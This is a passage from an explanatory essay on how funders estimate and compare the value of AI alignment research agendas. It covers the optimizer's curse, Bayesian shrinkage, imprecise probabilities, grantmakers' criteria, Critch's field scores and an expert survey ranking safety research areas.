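Their argument is strongest for total risk, which cancels out when she compares two alignment teams. It is weaker for the chance that a modest research project succeeds, because she can check those estimates against results. If she gives each of 100 independent projects a 20% chance and only ten succeed, she learns that she was too optimistic, since so few successes would have had less than a 1% chance if 20% had been right. Projects aimed at AI systems that don't exist yet are harder to score. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that the available data on existential risk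 in general are mostly unreliable in the range that matters.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that uncertainty about existential risk also weakens their own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

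The blogger Scott Alexander has defended putting rough numbers on events that happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the principle but think these particular numbers have too little support. Gregory Lewis has proposed showing how well supported a number is by stating how easily it would change. Suppose two researchers each give an agenda a 10% chance of success. One has already run a pilot study and expects another month of work to leave her estimate between 8% and 12%. The other thinks a month of work is equally likely to move his estimate to 1% or 19%. The funder should treat both estimates as 10% if she must decide today, but she has much more reason to pay for the second researcher's month of work.

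### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so on average the option is worth 0.85 less than she estimated. With 30 options, the average gap is about two standard deviations.

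The curse can be severe for research agendas. If six factors have independent tenfold ranges, the natural logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 1.7, so an error of one standard deviation makes the estimate too high or too low by a factor of about 5.5. If a funder estimated 30 agendas this way and all were worth 100 microdooms, the highest estimate would typically be around 3,000.

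The problem shrinks when the options really differ. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 because of a simulation error.

If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the option with the highest one is usually still the best choice, though the analyst should expect less from it than the estimate suggests. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, picking the highest can lead to a bad choice. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a choice among 30 charities, half with well-tested estimates and half with speculative ones. The speculative charities were no better or worse on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. Someone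 who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this worry about AI safety because people are much less certain of its value than of the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. The same problem could arise within alignment if the funder knows one team's field well and can only guess about the other's.

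### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst would believe about an option before seeing its estimate. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, and the errors are independent, the revised value is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

where

w = 1 / (1 + (error spread / prior spread)²)

The error spread is the standard deviation of the errors, and the prior spread is the standard deviation of the true values. An estimate with no error keeps its full weight, and a very noisy one moves nearly to the prior mean. In titotal's simulation, the well-tested estimates get a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones 0.2. Someone who ranked the charities by the revised values chose correctly between the leading well-tested charity and the leading speculative one about 75% of the time.

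Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about charity in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. BeerAdvocate built this preference into its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

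The same method works for quantities that vary by factors, such as the value of research, if the analyst applies it to their logarithms. Suppose the logarithms of agendas' true values have a spread of 1, so that one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7. The funder's product formula, with its error spread of 1.7, gives one agenda a value 100 times that of the typical agenda. The steps are:

1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6.
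2. The weight is 1 / (1 + 1.7²), or 0.26.
3. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.26 gives about 1.2.
4. Raising e to the power of 1.2 gives about 3.3.

The agenda is probably about three times as valuable as the typical one. Comparing expected values instead of medians gives a ratio of 2.9. Karnofsky complained that people who try to be conservative usually adjust far too little. An advocate who estimates this agenda at 100 times the typical value might cut that by 75% to allow for waste and failure, which would still leave it at 25 times.

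He also used the method against "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. If the value of your actions has a prior mean of zero and a spread of 1, and the stranger's claim implies a value of X with an error spread of X, the revised value is X / (X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for X = 10 and 0.001 for X = 1,000, so a larger threat deserves less attention.

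This result doesn't hold in the logarithmic version if the error stays at a factor of 5.5. In that version, a claim of 100 times the typical value shrinks to 3.3 times and a claim of a million times shrinks to about 35 times, so the larger claim still counts for more. A sceptic who wants extreme claims to count for less than moderate ones has to argue that extreme claims also have larger errors.

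In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that some scepticism like Karnofsky's was justified about a calculation that gave work on AI risk an astronomical value. One commenter asked whether the post was just a warning against treating raw measurements as considered beliefs. Another replied that considered beliefs have the same problem if each one leaves out information the options share.

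The funder therefore has to check whether her inputs already include a prior before she shrinks her estimate. If she put an agenda's chance of success at 10% after considering how rarely such agendas succeed, she has already used a prior for that factor, and shrinking the product as if she hadn't would count the same doubt twice. But few people compare their estimate for one agenda with their estimates for all the others they might have funded, so she probably still needs to shrink the product somewhat.

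### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has observed the value of even one alignment agenda, so nobody can calculate their average value the way BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (Technion lecture slides, 2025) makes this objection to the Bayesian remedy, questioning where the analyst gets the probability distributions. The table shows how much the answer depends on these distributions when the estimate is fixed at 100 times the typical value and the error spread at 1.7.

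| Prior spread, in natural logarithms | Value after shrinking, as a multiple of the typical agenda |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 33 |

The centre of the prior matters too. Suppose the prior has a spread of 1, and the funder knows A's field better than B's, so the error spread is 1 for A's estimate of 600 and 1.7 for B's estimate of 960.

| Median value of an agenda, in microdooms | Expected value of A after shrinking | Expected value of B after shrinking |
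|---|---|---|
| 100 | 315 | 259 |
| 300 | 545 | 587 |

She should choose A if the typical agenda is worth 100 microdooms and B if it is worth 300, but she probably has no better evidence about the typical agenda than about these two. If both estimates had the same error spread, the order would never change, but B's lead would shrink from 60% to about 13%.

The Technion slides instead recommend "satisficing", which means setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option that would still meet it under the largest error. If the funder wants at least 200 microdooms, A still meets that minimum if its estimate is 3 times too high, which is 1.1 of its error spreads. B still meets it if its estimate is 4.8 times too high, but that is only 0.9 of its larger error spreads, so A is more robust. If she wants at least 400, B is more robust. She no longer needs a prior, but her choice depends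 on the minimum she sets.

*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) describes an attempt to build the Bayesian correction into a spreadsheet for choosing where to donate. The uncorrected estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times as high as the one for animal advocacy, but much less certain. After the correction, AI safety research came out about half as valuable as animal advocacy.

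Dickens measured spreads in powers of ten. He put the uncertainty about the work needed to prevent unfriendly AI at 1.7, a factor of 50, and used a prior spread of 0.5 in most of his tests. With that prior, if a whole estimate had an error of 1.7, a value 100 times the typical one would shrink to only 1.4 times the typical one. AI safety would have come out ahead if he had cut the 1.7 to about 1 or widened the prior spread to 3.

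The prior also changed the size of the results. Dickens first assumed that the median project was worth 10 units for animal advocacy and 100 for effects on the far future, where one unit is the direct benefit of giving poor people the same amount in cash. This gave estimates of about 20,000 units for animal advocacy and 10,000 for AI safety. When he set all the medians to 1, the estimates fell to 240 and 119. He noted that a Pareto prior, which allows for more extreme values, would favor speculative work much more.

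The first version of the model also contained the kind of error it was meant to correct. It ranked persuading AI researchers to care about animals highest, and this appeared at least ten times better than any other option. Dickens then found an arithmetic mistake that had put the uncorrected estimate off by several orders of magnitude. With the mistake fixed, this option looked slightly worse than AI safety. The prior did not offset the mistake because he had set the error spread to cover his doubts about the inputs, not the chance that he had miscalculated.

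### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usually make these corrections with an explicit formula. GiveWell had looked closely at one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid and found major problems, which it describes in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky contrasted two ways of deciding. Sequence thinking means following one chain of reasoning, putting a number on each step and acting on the result, as with the product formula. Cluster thinking means considering what a decision looks like from several perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count. For example, in a passage quoted on the forum page of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than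 a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Cluster thinkers also tend to demand more evidence for a perspective when its practical implications are stranger.

A funder who thinks this way might treat the product formula as one of four perspectives, alongside an experienced researcher's judgement, the team's past work, and whether the project would still be useful if her threat model is wrong. If the other three favour project A, she would fund it even if project B scored a hundred times higher on the formula.

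The limit protects her from a single wild input, but if that input is right, the limit could lead her to pass over one of the few agendas that may account for most of the value. The perspectives may also be less independent than they look. For instance, if the experienced researcher supplied the numbers for the formula, the researcher's opinion counts twice. Karnofsky thought cluster thinking and sequence thinking were both manageable approximations to an ideal way of combining beliefs that nobody can carry out in full.

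GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to treating two equal probabilities alike when the reasoning behind one is much shakier. Shrinkage explains part of this intuition, because a shaky estimate that looks unusually good is probably too high. A funder who has already adjusted for that and can't wait for more evidence has less reason to hesitate.

### Ranges that leave two agendas unranked

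Some people think a single probability is the wrong way to express such weak evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, based on the three sides she has seen, but that number leaves out how much she doesn't know.

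Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The gap would then arise because the sceptics had much more evidence against catastrophe and the worried group admitted to much more ignorance. Participants weren't asked the questions that would show whether this is so.

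The method also requires judgement calls. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If each assigns it to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for combining their views. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that these numbers, too, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

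Ranges can also leave a funder unable to rank two agendas. Suppose she can say only that B's share of the risk is between 5% and 15%. B is then worth between 480 and 1,440 microdooms, while A is worth 600. If she refuses to treat any value in the range as more likely than another, then on her estimates neither agenda is better, and they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, raising A's value to 610 would make A better, but she still couldn't rank them because 610 is also inside B's range.

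This can lead her to a worse result through a series of permissible choices. She could switch from the improved version of A to B, then from B to the original A, and end up with 600 microdooms when she could have kept 610. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up, but she then needs a rule beyond comparing the two options in front of her.

A funder can sometimes rank two agendas even when their ranges overlap. If total risk is anywhere from 5% to 40%, A is worth between 150 and 1,200 microdooms and B between 240 and 1,920. But B is worth 1.6 times as much as A whatever the total risk is within that range. The funder should compare the agendas at each possible value of an input before she gives up on ranking them.

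### Consequences nobody has thought of

A range is only as reliable as the list of outcomes used to produce it. Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 work is about consequences that people are unaware of. A researcher who started on RLHF in 2017 could have estimated the probability that the method would fail, but would have found it much harder to account for a chatbot setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, the consequence people now argue about most.

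The funder could add a term for whatever she has missed. Suppose she gives agenda A a 10% chance of some unforeseen effect, whose average size could be anywhere from 10,000 microdooms of benefit to 10,000 of harm. The term adds between −1,000 and +1,000 to A's value, which now ranges from −400 to 1,600, so she can no longer say that funding A is better than doing nothing.

The usual answer to worries about unforeseen effects is that benefits and harms are equally likely, so they cancel out on average. That is reasonable when the estimator has no information either way, but harder to defend when she has some reason to expect both and can't tell which matter more. For example, safety techniques have often made AI products more useful, which speeds up development, but they have also drawn talented people into safety work.

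This problem may affect a comparison between two alignment teams less than a comparison between an alignment team and malaria nets. If both teams train similar researchers and publish similar machine-learning results, many of their unforeseen effects will be similar and cancel out. Fewer effects would cancel out between the brain-inspired team and the interpretability team, because they have less in common.

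### Choosing without numbers

A funder who refuses to calculate still makes implicit judgements, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. If she accepts the other inputs and chooses A because B's threat "seems minor", she is acting as if B's share of the risk is below 6.25%. Others can't see or dispute that estimate because she hasn't written it down.

The optimizer's curse also affects comparisons made without numbers. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares funding options informally still faces uncertainty and possible bias, and is still doing something like optimisation. titotal thinks that replacing a calculation with gut feeling makes the curse worse, because it adds another way to get the ranking badly wrong.

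Written numbers are also easier to correct. One commenter went through Dickens's spreadsheet cell by cell and objected, for example, to the assumption that people were a fifth as likely to aim for the worst possible future as for the best. Dickens agreed that this was too high and cut it to a fiftieth. The commenter could hardly have found that assumption if Dickens had written only that animal advocacy seemed more promising.

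Readers may take a published estimate more seriously than its author did. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Karnofsky also worried that if donors simply follow the highest estimate, a charity has no reason to publish details that might lower its own.

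How much precision the funder needs depends on her decision. A risk researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus says that people only really care about the probability of doom as it relates to specific decisions, and starts an analysis by finding the thresholds at which a decision would change. With the other inputs unchanged, B beats A whenever its chance of success is above 31.25%. If the funder can defend an estimate of "about even, and surely more than a third", she doesn't need to know whether the chance is 45% or 55%. If 27% seems just as reasonable to her as 50%, she can't use the calculation to choose between A and B, however precise its result is.

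## How research directions are compared in practice

Most funders choose between alignment projects by judgement, guided by a list of criteria. Although they make these choices often, clear examples of a grant decided by a calculation like the one for agendas A and B are hard to find. The closest funders usually come to multiplying probabilities is using a pair of expert ratings.

### What funders say they do

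Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and set a high bar for proposals in three. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to be an objective list of the most important ones.

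Practical applications of interpretability were among the favourites. The brain-inspired team from the first example would probably have had to apply under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which was one of the three areas with a high bar. So the two teams would have started from very different positions, without anyone estimating their effect on risk.

A later call from Coefficient Giving, for work on AI governance, closed in January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, staff "evaluate applications holistically". They consider whether a project has a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, as well as the applicant's track record, judgement and awareness of what could go wrong. They also consider cost-effectiveness, meaning whether the budget is reasonable for the project's goals. A project with a reasonable budget could meet that criterion even if achieving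 its goals would hardly affect the risk.

New grantees typically get $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and possibly more once there is evidence of success. This staged funding partly substitutes for a value-of-information calculation, because the first grant pays for evidence about whether a larger one is worthwhile.

Smaller funders use similar lists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an AI Safety Fund (AISF) that judged proposals about AI agents on impact, feasibility and relevance. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists theory of change, track record and marginal impact, although the fund will back some projects whose case for impact is vague. These criteria overlap with much of the product formula. A theory of change should explain which threat the work addresses and why developers would use it, a track record is evidence about the chance of success,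 and marginal impact is close to the counterfactual share.

A project's rating can depend heavily on whether a reviewer multiplies or averages its scores. If developers have only a 1% chance of adopting a method, multiplying by that chance reduces the method's estimated value to a hundredth of what it would be if adoption were certain. A reviewer who averages three scores would lower the project's rating by at most a third of the scale.

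Funders make some of their most important decisions before they have a proposal to score. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) says he spent most of his first year on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team trying to get better proposals, by suggesting topics to researchers or encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. One researcher asked for $10,000 of computing power. After several conversations, the researcher and a colleague received $1 million to start something larger. An estimate of the original proposal's value would not have covered the project that the funder eventually supported.

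The team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with only three people to investigate them. Mendel called the team's strategy "currently underdeveloped" and said the team often neglects an area because nobody has the time or expertise to judge it. A colleague replied that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory. A critic in the same discussion thought most of the organisation's grantmakers did not understand the hard parts of alignment well. All three agree that an area's funding depends partly on what the staff happen to know.

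Mendel also thinks the team's impact per dollar stayed about the same while its spending tripled. With logarithmic returns, impact per dollar should have fallen, unless the new staff found good projects that the existing staff would have missed. He believes they did, but gives no measurement.

If fundable projects are scarcer than money, ranking them matters less than finding more of them. EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and is betting on this approach by closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which is meant to pay for early-stage work quickly and tolerate failure.

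The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses numbers more directly. Its reviewers draw a curve for each applicant showing how the value of one more dollar falls as the grant grows. Software then gives each successive dollar to the applicant where it is worth most. Suppose a reviewer values the first dollar for team X at 10, falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar for team Y at 6, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. If there is $500,000 to spend, X gets $300,000 and Y gets $200,000, because at those amounts another dollar is worth 4 for either team.

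This follows the usual rule of moving money until an extra dollar does the same amount of good everywhere. But the reviewer chooses the curves by judgement and doesn't have to say whether X scored higher because its threat is larger or because its research is more likely to work.

A few people want something closer to GiveWell's published analyses of charities. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes a one-week attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of giving more money to AI safety nonprofits. Its author found more than 50 nonprofits, too many to evaluate at once.

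### Scores out of ten

An expert can also compare whole fields by scoring each on two or three scales. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten existing fields on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much a field's results would help prevent an existential catastrophe, after accounting for people who would use them for other purposes. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about existential risk would learn from the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, regardless of how much attention the field gets.

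| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
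| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised decision-makers) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with several AI systems | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and gave essentially no weight to other researchers' opinions. He didn't combine the scores into a ranking. If a funder multiplied each field's helpfulness score by its neglect score for 2020, accountability would come first with 56 and interpretability second with 48. With the neglect scores forecast for 2030, interpretability would drop to 16, behind four other fields.

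Part of that forecast has held up, since interpretability has become one of the most popular kinds of safety research. But Critch was forecasting technical progress, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders suggest that much of that progress hasn't happened yet.

The helpfulness scores depend on an unusual view of how research reduces risk. Critch thought the main benefit of research was to show that regulators' demands are feasible. For example, if researchers can already explain a model's decisions, a company will find it harder to claim that a law requiring explanations is impossible to follow. A funder who valued interpretability only as a way to monitor dangerous models would leave this benefit out. Critch also thought most work on aligning one AI system with one person did little for existential safety, so preference learning scored only 1.

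In a comment on Critch's post, Paul Christiano suspected that most of its unusual opinions came from unusual estimates of the size of each risk. Critch's reply partly confirmed this. He thought catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems with the wrong objectives, such as competition among many systems that each serve their own users well. In the product formula, Critch and Christiano disagreed about the removable share, which has no column in the table.

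Critch and Christiano also disagreed about robustness. Critch assumed that companies release an AI system once it is reliable enough, so better robustness research leads to an earlier release of a system about as reliable as it would have been anyway. Christiano assumed that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. A company with a better method might then release a somewhat slower but more reliable system, which would make the research more valuable. The score of 1 out of 10 therefore depends on a theory of how companies decide when to release their products.

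### A survey of 105 areas

Asking many specialists makes the result less dependent on one person's theory. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the broad categories they knew and rated areas within them, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

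For each area, respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

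An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top five, the bottom one, and several others relevant to the agendas discussed earlier. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
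| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
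| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

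Tests and monitoring did well, while mathematical theories of how neural networks learn took the last three places. But the exact order at the top means little with so few raters. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third.

Raters agreed much more about some areas than others. For monitoring AI agents, the variance of the ratings was about 0.5 for both importance and tractability. For building verifiable and robust AI architectures, which twelve people rated, it was 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability. On a five-point scale, a variance that large means that some people gave very high ratings and others very low ones, so the area's average importance rating of 3.92 does not reflect a consensus.

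If the funder's interpretability team is testing whether existing interpretability methods work, it is in an area that ranked 13th, and the raters mostly agreed. If it is identifying features and circuits inside models, it is in an area that ranked 60th and had the second-largest disagreement among raters. The brain-inspired agenda has no obvious place on the list, and the nearest entry, whole-brain emulation, received too few ratings to be ranked.

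Promise differs from expected risk reduction in several ways. People rate importance by imagining that the research has succeeded and that developers have put it into practice, so importance roughly covers the removable share and the removal fraction. Tractability covers the progress that $10 million would buy. The score omits the chance that developers adopt the result, the chance that somebody else would have found it, and the harm it might do. An area could also greatly reduce the risk of accidents that kill hundreds of people without affecting the risk of extinction.

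The ranking also depends on the assumed budget. Raters considered access control, which limits who can use a model and how, among the most important areas, but it scored badly because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. If $100 million raised its tractability score from 2.75 to 4.25, access control would tie for third place.

The scores also measure how strongly respondents agree, not how much an area would reduce risk. Someone who strongly agrees that an area would "significantly reduce" the risk could mean a reduction of 5% or 50%. The top area's promise is 4.6 times that of the bottom one, but if O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the ratio would have been 9.8. A funder can use the scores to decide which areas to look at first, but can't conclude that an area with twice the promise deserves twice the money.

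The ratings may also favour areas with enthusiastic researchers. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew. This is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it means that different people judged different areas, often including their own. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the results. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the ranking as one piece of evidence among many.

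### Ranking by neglect

Rethink Priorities commissioned a review of the AI safety landscape from Dickens, who had built the spreadsheet for choosing causes a decade earlier. This time he reached his recommendations mostly through written argument. He chose policy advocacy over technical research, mainly because he thought it was much more neglected and partly because he thought it was more likely to work. Alignment seemed nowhere near solved, whereas a California safety bill had passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it.

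Dickens also chose advocacy over policy research. According to an estimate from LinkedIn data, there were three times as many governance researchers as advocates. His top four projects included drafting legislation and talking to policymakers about existential risk.

He wrote down his reasons, so they are easy to check, and some are weaker than others. He hadn't seriously tried to estimate how much money goes to research and how much to advocacy, though much of his case depends on the difference. He also ruled out technical research before looking for projects in it, because other funders had more expertise there. That is a good reason for him to spend his three months elsewhere, but a weaker one for a donor to avoid technical research, since the donor could give through those funders.

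At one point he does multiply a few quantities. He supposes that an AI aligned with human values has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. Work on making AI good for animals gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. He argues that the next dollar therefore does more good there than in AI safety, if the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent.

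The conclusion depends almost entirely on a judgement about how bad a catastrophe from misaligned AI would be compared with aligned AI that is bad for animals, which Dickens didn't quantify. Suppose misaligned AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that AI is aligned but bad for animals is then 75% × 20%, or 15%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and equally easy to prevent, work for animals is the better choice whenever it gets less than 15/25, or 60%, as much money as work on misalignment. Dickens's threshold of 20% was cautious on those assumptions. But if the catastrophe is 100 times worse than the bad outcome for animals, the threshold falls to 0.6%.

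### Energy research and drug portfolios

Other fields have multiplied estimates like these for decades. In 2005 and 2007, the US National Research Council published *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE*, which describes a method for valuing the Department of Energy's research. Panels of experts estimate the chance that a technology will work, the chance that it will succeed in the market, and the benefits if it does both. They make each estimate twice, with and without government funding for the research.

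Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of technical success with government money and 20% without it. It has a 50% chance of market success either way, and would be worth $10 billion. The programme is then worth

(30% − 20%) × 50% × $10 billion = $500 million

Technical success corresponds to p in the product formula, market success to a, and the comparison with a case without government money to c. The panels also repeat the estimate for different futures, such as one with high oil prices and one with limits on carbon emissions. A funder could do the same with short and long AI timelines.

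The Council had a record of returns on past research to work from, and alignment funders have nothing comparable. The Council's earlier study, *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), found that about $7 billion of research on energy efficiency had produced roughly $30 billion in economic benefits, mostly from a few modest projects on refrigerators, fluorescent lighting and window glass.

Drug companies commonly multiply a drug's chance of approval by its expected profits. *How SmithKline Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) describes a company whose teams used to argue for their own projects, until a new process required each team to present four plans: the current one, one with more money, one with less, and one that closed the project but kept as much of its value as possible. Other managers then reviewed the estimates before anyone allocated the money.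 The company calculated that the resulting portfolio was worth 30% more for the same spending.

That 30% comes from the company's own forecasts, so it shows that the process changed decisions but not that the new decisions were better. AstraZeneca provides some evidence about outcomes. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that 4% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates made it through phase III trials between 2005 and 2010, compared with 19% between 2012 and 2016, after the company changed how it chose projects.

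The rise in the success rate is large, but the company changed many things at once and had no comparison group. It also tested fewer drugs, which could raise the rate without producing more medicines. The new approach was a checklist with five headings, such as whether the company had the right biological target and the right patients. The rise is evidence that careful selection can help, but not that multiplying probabilities works better than asking good questions.

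Alignment funders could copy the four plans more easily than the financial forecasts. The interpretability team might say what it would do with half the money or twice as much, and how it would pass on its tools if it had to stop. Funders would then compare the effects of changes they can make.

### Researchers who distrust the exercise

A handful of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed with the project's aim because they thought people in AI safety typically spend too long on theories of impact, meaning accounts of how a piece of work would reduce risk. The interviewer also asked what mistakes the field had made, and one common answer was that it relied too much on theoretical argument.

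This objection has some merit, because researchers often find out what a method is good for by trying it, and a month spent refining an estimate is a month without experiments. The objection is weaker for funders, who have to choose between teams anyway. It also depends on how long the estimate takes. An afternoon with the product formula is very little time compared with several years on an agenda that addresses the wrong threat.

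Two of the interviewees offered a rule that avoids most of the estimating. They wanted researchers to focus on the possibility that the first human-level AI will resemble today's language models, however likely that is, because people can study those models now. They compared this to dodging an oncoming truck even though heart disease is more likely to kill you.

The rule favours interpretability over the brain-inspired agenda, but researchers still have to judge the share of the risk that each agenda could remove. If human-level AI has only a 5% chance of resembling today's models, research that works only on those models can't remove much of the risk. Seven of the interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a language model with improvements, and four leaned towards something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, pointed out that many people had once expected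 it to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about.
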